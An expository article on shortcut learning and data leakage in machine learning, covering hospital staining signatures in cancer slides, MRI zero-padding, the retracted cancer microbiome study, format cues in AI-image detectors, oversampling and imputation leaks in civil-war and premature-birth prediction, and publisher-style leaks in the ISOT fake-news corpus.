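Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue, and each step in making a slide can leave a trace. A laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin, slices it, stains it with the dyes hematoxylin and eosin, and scans the result. Dye formulas, staining times and scanner settings vary between laboratories.

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) tested how well networks could identify the hospital that submitted each slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that much of the field depends on. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. A network given only patients' clinical data averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients probably explain little of the networks' performance.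 Standard methods for making the slides' colors more uniform lowered the scores, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every method and type of cancer.

Howard and colleagues then measured how much the hospital contributed to other predictions. They trained each model twice. The first time, patients from one hospital could be in both the training and the test data. The second time, every hospital's patients stayed on one side of the split, so a model could not gain from having learned that hospital's typical patients. These are some of the AUCs:

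| Prediction | Cancer | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous cell lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mutation in the gene RHOA | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tumor type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

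Models could predict 56 of the 58 characteristics tested when the hospitals were mixed, but 20 of those were no longer detectable when the hospitals were kept apart. The average loss over all 58 was 0.069, much smaller than the worst cases in the table. Predictions barely changed for tumor grade and hormone-receptor status, which have a clear basis in the appearance of the tissue, and for several mutations, including those in TP53 for three of the cancers. As in the hip-fracture studies, the artifact mattered most where the models had little visible evidence to use.

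The University of Chicago's breast cancer slides show how this can harm individual patients. The university's hospital was the only one in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained with the hospitals mixed wrongly assigned African ancestry to its patients with European ancestry more often than models trained with the hospitals kept apart did. The comparison included only 20 patients, three of them with European ancestry.

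Keeping hospitals apart is a strict test, and it can lower a score for reasons unrelated to artifacts. If a real biological pattern occurs at only one hospital, a model not trained on that hospital's patients cannot learn it. Some of the mutations were also so rare that their scores could have changed by chance. Howard and colleagues did not separate the effects of staining from those of scanning or image compression, though they suspect staining was the main cause.

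A network can recognize the source of a slide without any medical training. *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. The features of a network trained on images of everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Those of a network with the same structure, trained to classify the cancers in TCGA, did so with more than 86% accuracy. The second network's features may simply have described tissue better. Learning to recognize the hospital could also have helped that network during training, because the hospitals submitted different mixes of cancers. Compression helped the encoders trained on photographs in much the same way.

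### Acquisition settings and a patient's race

Networks can also predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* tested several explanations for this. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, while the image models reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body mass index. In mammograms, the image model had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for breast density and 0.61 for density and age together. These tests make a few simple physical explanations unlikely, but they do not show what the networks use.

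*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter in *Nature Communications*, which found that acquisition parameters influence how well AI recognizes race in chest X-rays. Triage may be one reason. Portable X-rays are usually taken with the beam entering from the front, so if a hospital uses them more often for Black patients than for white patients, the beam's direction becomes weak evidence of race.

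A model's ability to predict race could therefore reflect unequal access to care, or different hospitals serving different neighborhoods, in addition to any physical differences. Lotter also found that mitigating the acquisition factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a model to miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. The acquisition settings therefore affected diagnoses as well as the prediction of race, but other signals may remain after accounting for them.

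### Models and benchmarks in 2026

Many medical models now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned to describe images and that other researchers adapt to their own tasks. Some add a language model so that users can ask questions about an image. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, July 2026) examined the data behind models that answer questions about tissue slides. It compared eight training collections with four benchmarks whose test slides all came from TCGA.

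The overlap was often large. One training collection, WSI-Bench, included 92.3% of the patients in one benchmark and every patient in another, WSI-VQA. WSI-VQA kept the patients in its own training and test sets separate, but every hospital in its test set was also in its training set. A model tested only on new patients can therefore still benefit from traces of laboratories it saw in training. The training collection with the least overlap shared no patients with any of the four benchmarks, but it included about a tenth of the hospitals in three of them.

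Zhang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between slide embeddings from two foundation models, CONCH and TITAN. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For TITAN, slides from different hospitals had an average similarity of 0.233. The average was 0.506 higher for slides from different patients at the same hospital, and 0.669 higher for slides from the same patient. For CONCH, the increases were 0.183 and 0.272. In both models, the increase for different patients at the same hospital was at least two-thirds as large as the increase for the same patient.

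Some of this similarity may come from the disease rather than from staining and scanning, because two slides from the same hospital are also more likely to show the same type of cancer, which a good model should recognize. The overlap between training and test data is well established, but the similarity scores alone cannot show how much the models rely on signals from the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues also found that one published model's accuracy differed measurably between leaked and clean cases, which is further evidence that the overlap matters.

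The design of these systems makes such traces hard to remove. A slide can contain tens of thousands of image patches, so developers usually compute the embeddings once and leave the image encoder unchanged while they train the language model. Later training can reduce the weight the system gives to the hospital's traces, but the embeddings will still contain them.

The evidence for chest X-rays is less direct. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) reports that trained probes could recover an image's source from the embeddings of vision-language models. The images came from OpenI, which does not identify hospitals, so the sources were groups based on how the files were organized. The probes may have recovered differences between hospitals or something else about how the collection was assembled. Tests with *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit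 for detecting shortcuts, found stronger evidence of a shortcut based on patients' sex in the Boston X-rays than in CheXpert, another large collection, so checking a model on one collection is not enough to clear it for use on another.

Newer imaging methods have the problem too. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of light into the body and records the sound waves the tissue gives off. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* found that differences between two devices were enough to cause shortcut learning. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* investigates biases from the equipment visible in videos of keyhole gallbladder operations.

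Using a single machine would not necessarily help. According to the photoacoustic study, a device's sensor can wear out and its software can change. If researchers examine all their patients in the spring and all their healthy volunteers in the autumn, those changes could predict who is ill. Using many devices makes each one less informative about who is ill, but only if each is used on a similar mix of sick and healthy people.

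## Preprocessing artifacts from padding, compression, normalization and resampling

Even when one machine captures every image, later processing can distort a model's score. Padding, compressing, normalizing or resampling the data can make the task easier, encode the label in the data, or leak information from the test cases into training. Testing on new cases exposes the leak, but it can miss the other two problems if the new cases are processed the same way.

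### Zero-padding in MRI reconstruction

An MRI scanner measures the strength of the wave patterns, from broad to fine, that make up an image. These measurements form a grid called k-space. Values near the center describe overall brightness and shape, and values near the edge describe fine detail. The inverse Fourier transform turns the grid into an image.

Measuring the whole k-space grid is slow, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct an image from a fraction of it. To test an algorithm, they take a complete grid, discard most of the values, reconstruct an image from the rest, and compare it with the image from the complete grid. This requires raw scanner data, which few public databases offer. Many more offer finished images, so researchers often download those and convert them back to k-space. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, showed that testing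 on this converted data makes algorithms look better than they are.

Many commercial scanners use zero-padding to enlarge the image, surrounding the measured k-space grid with zeros before converting it. They then combine the signals from several receiver coils into an image with no negative values. After this step, converting the image back to k-space gives artificial values around the border instead of zeros, so the whole grid looks like real measurements.

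If a scanner measures a 100 by 100 grid of values and pads it to 200 by 200, only the central 10,000 of the 40,000 positions hold real data. A researcher who keeps 17% of the positions, or 6,800, will report that the algorithm needs about a sixth of the usual measurements. That would be right if the 6,800 positions were spread evenly, because they would include 1,700 of the real values. But the usual sampling schemes favor the center. Shimron and colleagues found that, with double padding, a scheme that weakly favored the center kept 24% of the real data and one that strongly favored it kept 38%, which would be 3,800 values in this example.

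To measure this effect, Shimron and colleagues prepared raw knee scans with different amounts of padding, then trained and tested compressed sensing, dictionary learning and a neural network separately on each version. Double padding, often the default in commercial scanners, reduced the average error by 26% to 42%. The largest reduction was for dictionary learning, from 0.0138 to 0.0080. The error fell because the algorithms received more of the true data, not because they had improved.

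The error measure cannot reveal the problem because it compares the reconstruction with a reference image made from the same padded data. Comparing the reconstruction with an unprocessed image would help, but the database doesn't include one.

JPEG storage has a similar effect. Compression discards detail, and a simpler image is easier to reconstruct from few measurements. In one example, the neural network's error was 30% lower with JPEG's default quality setting of 75 than without compression, although the reconstructions looked alike. At a setting of 20, the algorithms' average errors were 15% to 67% lower, even though the images looked worse. The reference images had lost the same detail, so its absence did not count as an error.

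Networks trained on processed data also did worse on unprocessed data, which is what they would receive in a hospital. The performance of a network trained with double padding fell by 47% on unpadded data. Some fine details of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, were barely visible in the reconstructions.

Processing does not always help every algorithm equally, although some researchers argue that it does and that processed data are therefore good enough for comparing algorithms. In Shimron and colleagues' results for the weaker sampling scheme, compressed sensing and the neural network had the same error without padding, 0.0131. With double padding, the network's error was 0.0081 and that of compressed sensing was 0.0098. Shimron and colleagues agree that comparisons on processed data are sometimes useful, but point out that researchers also compare scan speeds across papers.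 A group could report a tenfold speedup when the real one was only twofold, and more careful groups would then struggle to publish honest results.

The study did not count how many published results have this problem, but it found signs of zero-padding in images from two public databases. Researchers can check for padding by converting an image to k-space, and can crop away any padded border they find.

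### The cancer microbiome

The MRI algorithms performed the intended task, but under easier conditions. A transformation can also create a signal that lets a model bypass the task entirely.

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, 2020), Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported that most major types of cancer have their own mixture of microbes. They searched the genetic sequences in TCGA, the collection behind the tissue-slide studies, for fragments of bacterial and viral DNA or RNA. Their models could distinguish 32 of 33 types of cancer from the others, mostly with 95% to 100% accuracy. They also found microbial signatures in blood, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer. The study helped launch a company, Micronoma.

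Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, identified two serious errors, one of which was in the counts. Poore and colleagues had identified each fragment by comparing it with a database of microbial genomes that did not include the human genome. Some unfinished bacterial genomes in such databases contain stretches of human DNA by mistake, so human fragments can match them and count as bacteria. For bladder cancer, the original data had an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per sample, while the reanalysis found 36.

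The other error arose when Poore and colleagues normalized the counts to remove batch effects. In one of the clearest examples, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no fragments of *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, and the remaining sample had two. After normalization, 71 of the 79 samples from one adrenal cancer had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the collection had a value that low or lower. A model could therefore recognize the cancer quite well from a virus that none of the cancer's samples contained. This virus was the most important input in one of the original models for that cancer.

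To test how well a model could classify tumors from such marks alone, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumors and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, so a classifier could learn nothing from the raw data. They then replaced the zeros with their normalized values and ran the original study's code. The median classifier detected 94% of the tumors of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 types of cancer, the AUC was at least as high as in the original study.

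Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), a group that included many of the original authors, replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that the normalization program never received the type of cancer. They also trained models on the raw and the normalized data from each sequencing center separately. The two kinds of model performed equally well and relied on similar microbes. When they repeated the work with cleaner databases and more thorough removal of human DNA, they still found differences between cancers.

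But a normalization program can mark a class without receiving its label. For example, if one center sequenced most samples of a certain cancer, correcting for the center could shift all the zeros in those samples to a similar new value. Comparing models within one center would not reveal this, because the mark only helps a model tell apart samples from different centers. Gihawi and colleagues could not determine which step of the normalization had gone wrong, so this is only one possible explanation. The reply's within-center comparison supports the idea that the raw data contain some signal, but it doesn't validate models trained on the pooled, normalized data.

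*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert reviewers confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them were no longer supported. Rob Knight, who led the study, said the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

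The error had already spread to more than a dozen other studies that had used the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted one of them, a study on predicting survival and drug response, after they reanalyzed their data with an updated method and could not reproduce their results (*Retraction Note*).

Researchers still disagree about the separate question of whether cancers have distinctive microbes. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, examined 5,734 TCGA samples and found no evidence of a microbial community in any type of cancer. They did find microbes already known to cause cancer. For example, 50 of 64 cervical tumors had more than 1,000 fragments of a human papillomavirus, the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

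*Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the updated data from the two opposing groups across 24 types of cancer. For 19 or 20 of them, depending on which group's data the comparison started from, one group's results for a cancer resembled the other group's results for the same cancer more than those for other cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signatures are biological, not artifacts of processing. The agreement makes it less likely that either group's software created the signatures, but it doesn't rule out contamination in the hospital or the sequencing laboratory, because both groups analyzed largely the same samples. Both datasets were also poor at detecting *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B in liver cancer when checked against clinical tests.

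### Detectors of AI-generated images

File formats can also reveal the label. Detectors of AI-generated images are trained on real photographs and generated pictures, which usually come from different sources. In all six common collections that *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined, most or all of the real images had been compressed as JPEGs, while the generated ones were PNG files, a format that loses no detail.

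Grommelt and colleagues studied one of these collections, GenImage, more closely. It combines photographs from ImageNet with pictures from eight generators. Detectors trained on it often misclassified generated pictures as real after compression. To check whether this happened only because compression erased the generators' traces, they also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of these photographs as real, rising to 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavier compression. The detector was therefore using compression itself as evidence that an image was real.

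Image size also affected detection. Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size. The detectors resized everything to 224 by 224 pixels, but the difference was still detectable. A detector trained on 128-pixel pictures from the generator BigGAN recognized most photographs as real, except very small ones.

Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on photographs and generated pictures with the same compression and similar sizes. Although this cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. Accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when detectors trained on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion were tested on pictures from Wukong, which are the same size. The earlier detectors had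 probably done well on Wukong partly because the sizes matched.

A detector can also depend too heavily on the orientation of an image. *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (Lorch and Böhme, 2024) trained a detector on pairs made up of a photograph and the same photograph after it had passed through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL, the part of the generator that compresses images and restores them. The detector was 100% accurate on new pairs, but rotating the test images by 90 degrees reduced its accuracy to 67%. It still recognized every real photograph but found only 35% of the fakes.

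Unlike the JPEG difference, this trace is real evidence of generation, because the generator itself leaves it. The autoencoder adds a fine pattern in one direction but not the other, and the detector had learned to recognize the pattern only in its usual orientation. Someone could evade the detector by generating a scene on its side and then turning the picture upright. The size of the drop depends on the generator, and accuracy fell only to 98.9% for DALL·E Mini. Lorch and Böhme used uncompressed images and one type of network, so the effect may differ for pictures found online.

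Later work has tried to make the two classes more alike. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for collections with compressed and uncompressed photographs. Its detector relies on a model of real images, so it does not learn the format difference from labeled examples. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests detectors on a version of GenImage whose generated pictures are compressed similarly to the photographs. It also uses pictures generated from descriptions of real photographs, so the subjects match.

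Real and generated images matched in format and subject still differ in other ways. Grommelt and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of web images, whereas GenImage's photographs come from ImageNet. A detector might therefore learn to distinguish the styles of the two collections.

### Oversampling before the split

Preprocessing can also leak information from the test set, often when researchers oversample a rare class by adding copies or artificial examples of it.

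Suppose a dataset has records of ten pregnancies, eight that lasted to term and two, Anna's and Beth's, that ended early. To balance the classes, a researcher makes three extra copies of each early record. There are now 16 records, eight of each kind, and the researcher randomly puts half of them in the test set. The chance that all four of Anna's records end up in the same set is only about 8%. Otherwise, the model is tested on a copy of a record it was trained on, label included. The model doesn't need to have memorized that label, because only early births have copies, so any test record that exactly matches a training record must be an early birth.

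Splitting the data before oversampling prevents leakage from the test set into training. If Anna's record is in the training set and Beth's is in the test set, the researcher can copy Anna's as often as necessary without giving the model any information about Beth's.

Many researchers use SMOTE, which creates new records instead of copying existing ones. It takes two similar records a and b from the rare class and creates a + λ(b − a), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a measurement is 30 in a and 50 in b, and λ is 0.25, the new value is 35. If researchers do this before splitting the data, a training record may be partly made from a test record. Imputation, which fills in missing values, can also leak test information into the training data if it uses the whole dataset, as it did in research on predicting civil wars.

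In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 records of random numbers and randomly labeled 10% of them positive, so there was nothing to learn. A model reached an AUC of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before splitting the data, and 0.48 when they applied it afterward.

They suspected the same mistake in research on premature birth. A public database contains recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Of 24 machine-learning studies that used it, Vandewiele and colleagues considered the evaluation sound in only three. Eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting, and many of these reported nearly perfect predictions. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all 11 methods and tried both orders. These are the AUCs for four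 of them:

| Method | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling first | Rebuilt, splitting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| Neural network | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |
| AdaBoost | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

When the data was split before oversampling, none of the 11 methods had an AUC above 0.63 at the standard settings. Vandewiele and colleagues had to guess some details that the papers left out, so their versions may differ slightly from the originals. But they filled the gaps as favorably as they could, and still came close to the published scores only when they oversampled before splitting. Oversampling was still useful when done after the split, raising the AUC of every method by between 0.02 and 0.11.

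*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) offers a quicker check than rebuilding 11 studies. It tests whether a paper's scores are mathematically possible given the number of records the paper says it used. It uses the premature-birth studies as one example and concludes that such checks can reveal this kind of oversampling without rebuilding any models.

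The same mistake produced a widely reported result about music. In *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023) played 24 songs to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. A streaming service had classified 13 of the songs as hits and 11 as flops. A commercial program used the heart data to estimate how absorbed the listeners were, and the researchers averaged the results for each song. A simple statistical model using two of these averages identified hits with 69% accuracy.

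Because 24 songs are too few for machine learning, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial records with the same statistical properties, more than 400 for every real song. They trained a model on half of these records and tested it on the other half, where it was 97.2% accurate. Nearly all of the model's predictive power came from k-nearest neighbors, which classifies a record by finding the most similar ones in the training data. This method benefits greatly when the training and test data both contain many variations on the same 24 songs.

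Merritt and colleagues also tested the model on the 24 real songs, and it classified 23 correctly. But they had used those same songs to generate the training data. They acknowledged that they had no other songs to test it on and that the model might have overfitted.

Researchers at Princeton University corrected the error and tested the models again on the original data. Accuracy was little better than random. They also reached 100% accuracy on the artificial records, which shows that a high score on those records means little. With 24 songs, even a properly designed test could give only a rough estimate of how well the method works.

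## Leakage cases in the social sciences

Social scientists train models to forecast wars, recognize false news and find automated accounts, and their data are especially prone to leakage. Judging each record separately takes a lot of work, so researchers often label by source, for example treating everything from one publisher as true and everything from another as false. A model can then predict the label from any trace of the source.

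The events may also be rare. In one civil-war study that Kapoor and Narayanan examined, a war began in only 11 of the 15,744 test records. The model's AUC was 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.66 to 0.95, was too wide to show that it beat the alternatives. Records also depend on each other over time. A country at war this year was usually at war last year, so a random split can put neighboring years of the same war in both the training and test sets. Many values are also missing, and filling them in can reveal the outcome.

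### Predicting civil wars

*Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016) reported that random forests predict the start of civil wars much better than logistic regression, the field's usual method. Logistic regression gives each input a single weight and adds up the results. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs. Other researchers soon made similar claims for complex models.

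Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data, and 12 of the 15 shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, the same four that claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading political science journals. The errors were visible only in the code and data.

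Muchlinski and colleagues tested their models on data from after 2000, in which more than 95% of the values were missing. The test data had no values for 70 of the 90 inputs. The researchers filled the gaps with a program that received the training and test data together, including whether each test case had ended in war.

Suppose that in the training data, agricultural exports average 30% of the economy when a war begins and 20% otherwise. Two test countries have no export figure, and a war is about to begin in one of them. A program that uses the outcomes to fill in missing values will give that country a figure near 30% and the other a figure near 20%. The model can then use these made-up figures to tell the countries apart. Without the outcomes or any other information about the two countries, the program would give both the same figure.

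A preprint of the Princeton University study includes a simulation of this effect using a single economic variable, whose average is one standard deviation higher in war cases than in peace cases. The two groups overlap so much that no rule based on the complete data could be right more than about 69% of the time. The researchers deleted up to 95% of the values at random and filled them in with the same method. The more values they deleted, the higher the model's measured accuracy became.

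The leak helped random forests more than logistic regression. In the real data, the made-up values for peaceful cases fell within a narrow range. A decision tree can check whether a value lies inside that range, but logistic regression can only raise or lower its estimate steadily as the value increases.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the filled-in training data, so their results had the same problem. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed all three studies without filling in the training and test data together. These are the AUCs for the best complex model and the best logistic regression in each study:

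| Study | Complex, published | Logistic, published | Complex, corrected | Logistic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Even Wang's remaining difference of 0.01 depends on mixing years across the training and test data. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, the best complex model scored 0.77 and the best logistic regression scored 0.80. The older logistic regression models did this well although their creators had designed them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

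The corrected scores are still uncertain. The first study's test data contained only 19 wars, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not endorse testing on data with 95% of the values missing. For the other two studies, they say their corrected scores may be upper bounds, because they filled in the missing values for each whole test set together, while a real forecaster might receive one case at a time. The program they used for this also requires the outcome of every record, so some leakage may remain.

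The fourth study, by Aaron Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), had a different flaw. Its inputs included the number of wars in progress and other researchers' records of when wars had begun, which nearly give away the answer. When these variables were removed, and others that a war might affect, such as national income, were replaced with their values from the previous year, the accuracy of the study's AdaBoost model fell from 99.0% to 97.4%. Predicting that each country will stay at war or at peace, as in the year before, is right 97.5% of the time. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had compared their models with a much weaker rule, always predicting peace, which is right 86.1% of the time.

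### The original authors' reply

Muchlinski and colleagues had already replied to two critiques. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, argued that the 2016 study used the same procedure both to tune the random forest and to estimate its error, and that its conclusions did not hold once they corrected this. Wang found that some published figures did not match the results.

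Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues replied in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018). They admitted that two figures were wrong, and that a team member had posted the wrong code and data for the test on later years and then lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the analysis, got similar results and stood by their findings. They also argued that accuracy is a poor standard for rare events, because a model that always predicts peace would be right 98.4% of the time in their training source, where wars began in only 115 of the 7,140 country-years.

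That argument is sound, but it does not address the leak, which also raised the AUC. The reply cited Wang's replication and Colaresi and Mahmood's results as support, but both had used the same filled-in data, so neither was independent confirmation. Kapoor and Narayanan later found the same error in the revised code.

### The ISOT fake-news corpus

Researchers often train fake news detectors on the ISOT corpus, known on Kaggle as "Fake and Real News". It contains 21,417 articles from Reuters, labeled real, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, labeled fake. The labels therefore describe the publishers, and nobody needed to check whether each article was true.

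Detectors trained on the corpus routinely score above 0.98 in accuracy and F1. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged articles that are fake, with recall, the share of fake articles that the model flags. It is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, set out to discover what these scores measure, and found three leaks:

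- The subject field gives away the label. Real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and fake ones have six others, such as "left-news". A classifier that received only this field had an F1 of 1.000.
- The name Reuters appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- Many articles occur more than once, so a random split puts exact copies of 19.4% of the test articles in the training set.

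Fixing these leaks changed little. Without the subject field, a logistic regression had an F1 of 0.9935. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates as well lowered this only to 0.9814.

The remaining signal was spread across the publishers' writing styles. Reuters articles used "said" and the names of weekdays more often, while the fake articles had more phrases like "featured image" and "getty images". The classifier still reached an F1 of 0.926 with the 1,000 most informative words deleted, and the same score using only the headlines. Training on 543 articles gave 0.933. Such words and phrases reflect how newsrooms and websites present their material and would be just as common in a false Reuters report as in a true one.

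### Separating class balance from a real loss

Verma then tested whether the models worked on new topics, training them on Reuters political news and three categories of fake news and testing them on Reuters world news and the other three categories of fake news. The best linear model's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067.

Part of this drop has nothing to do with the model. In the original test, 46.1% of the articles were fake, compared with 11.9% in the test on new topics. With fewer fake articles, false alarms make up a larger share of everything the model flags, even if it is no worse at telling the two kinds apart. On the new topics, the model caught 95% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the real ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 articles with each balance:

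| Test articles | Fake, caught | Fake, missed | Real, flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 fake, 539 real | 438 | 23 | 30 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 119 fake, 881 real | 113 | 6 | 48 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Verma made the same comparison with the actual articles, randomly discarding real ones from the new topics until 46.1% of the rest were fake. The F1 averaged 0.9427 over 20 repetitions. Nearly 14 points of the 18-point drop therefore came from the changed balance of real and fake articles, and about five came from the model performing worse. On the original topics, the model had wrongly flagged only 0.6% of real articles as fake.

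Verma also reports that average precision, a summary of precision across all possible cutoffs, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision depends on the class balance, as precision does, so this 5.2-point drop may not be the pure loss of discrimination that the audit takes it to be. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the class balance, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872. This means that the model ranked a random fake article and a random real one in the wrong order in 1.28% of pairs, up from 0.05%. By this measure, the model did lose some discrimination but still ranks articles well.

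Splitting the articles by date caused no such loss. With the balance matched, the F1 on later articles was 0.9914. The publishers' styles had not changed much over the period, so a model that recognized those styles could still do well.

### A larger model and a different corpus

The audit also tested DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters. On the original topics, it outperformed the linear model, with an F1 of 0.9993. On the new topics, its average precision fell to 0.8711 and its F1 fell to 0.2592, because it flagged almost everything as fake. Matching the balance raised the F1 only to 0.689. Choosing the best cutoff on the unmatched test would have raised it to 0.802, so much of the drop came from a bad cutoff.

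DistilBERT also did worse on measures that don't depend on a cutoff. In five training runs with different random seeds, its average precision on the new topics was always below the linear model's. Validation scores, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, did not reveal this weakness. The validation data came from the training topics, and DistilBERT's F1 on them was 0.9995.

Verma concludes that DistilBERT used its extra capacity to exploit the shortcut. That is plausible, but only DistilBERT's text kept punctuation and digits; the linear model's text had neither. Verma argues that this difference could only help DistilBERT, but punctuation is also part of a publisher's style, so it may have strengthened the shortcut. The audit also tested only one model of DistilBERT's type.

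Finally, Verma trained the models on the whole ISOT corpus and tested them on LIAR, a dataset of short political statements fact-checked by PolitiFact. The AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing, and every model was less accurate than labeling every statement real. The models had not learned a general way to recognize falsehood. The result is weaker evidence of how they would handle articles from new publishers, because LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles average 415.

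### Face photographs and sexual orientation

Just as a publisher's style is a proxy for truth in the ISOT corpus, people's style may be a proxy for their biology in face photographs, though this is disputed. In 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study of 35,326 photographs from a dating website. They inferred people's sexual orientation from the sex of the partners they were looking for. Given one photograph of each person, their model distinguished gay from heterosexual people with an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. They considered the results consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

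Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov objected that the model could be using makeup, glasses, facial hair and the angle of the camera. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. If gay and heterosexual people tend to hold the camera differently, a model could be detecting that habit rather than a difference in facial structure.

John Leuner tested some of these explanations in *A Replication Study* (2019), using 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. A deep neural network predicted sexual orientation with 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women. A model based on face shape reached 62% and 72%. Leuner then trained a model on highly blurred images, which retain brightness and the main colors but little detail of the nose or jaw. It did about as well as the face-shape model, at 63% and 72%.

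The results support only part of the objection. Head pose was not correlated with sexual orientation in Leuner's data, which is evidence against the camera-angle explanation. The models' predictions also stayed the same when people in a set of portraits changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair or pose. But the blurred images show that a model can predict orientation without fine facial detail, so its success is not evidence of a difference in bone structure. Brightness and color can depend on grooming, lighting or the choice of photograph.

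Wang and Kosinski could answer that they never attributed the whole signal to anatomy, since their paper lists grooming style as well as fixed features such as nose shape among the features their model used. They also chose a network built to recognize the same person in different photographs, which should make it less sensitive to pose and lighting. Their warning about privacy holds even if the entire signal comes from grooming, because a government could still use it to identify gay people from their dating photographs. Their claim about hormones is much harder to support with pictures that people chose in order to attract partners. A stronger test would use photographs taken under the same conditions for everyone, without makeup or glasses, though this would not remove every effect of lifestyle.

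### Bot detection on Twitter

Researchers who study automated accounts on Twitter (now X) seldom know for certain which accounts are bots. They usually label accounts by human judgment or by rules, such as counting celebrities' accounts as human. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) asked how much researchers can learn about bots in general from the resulting datasets.

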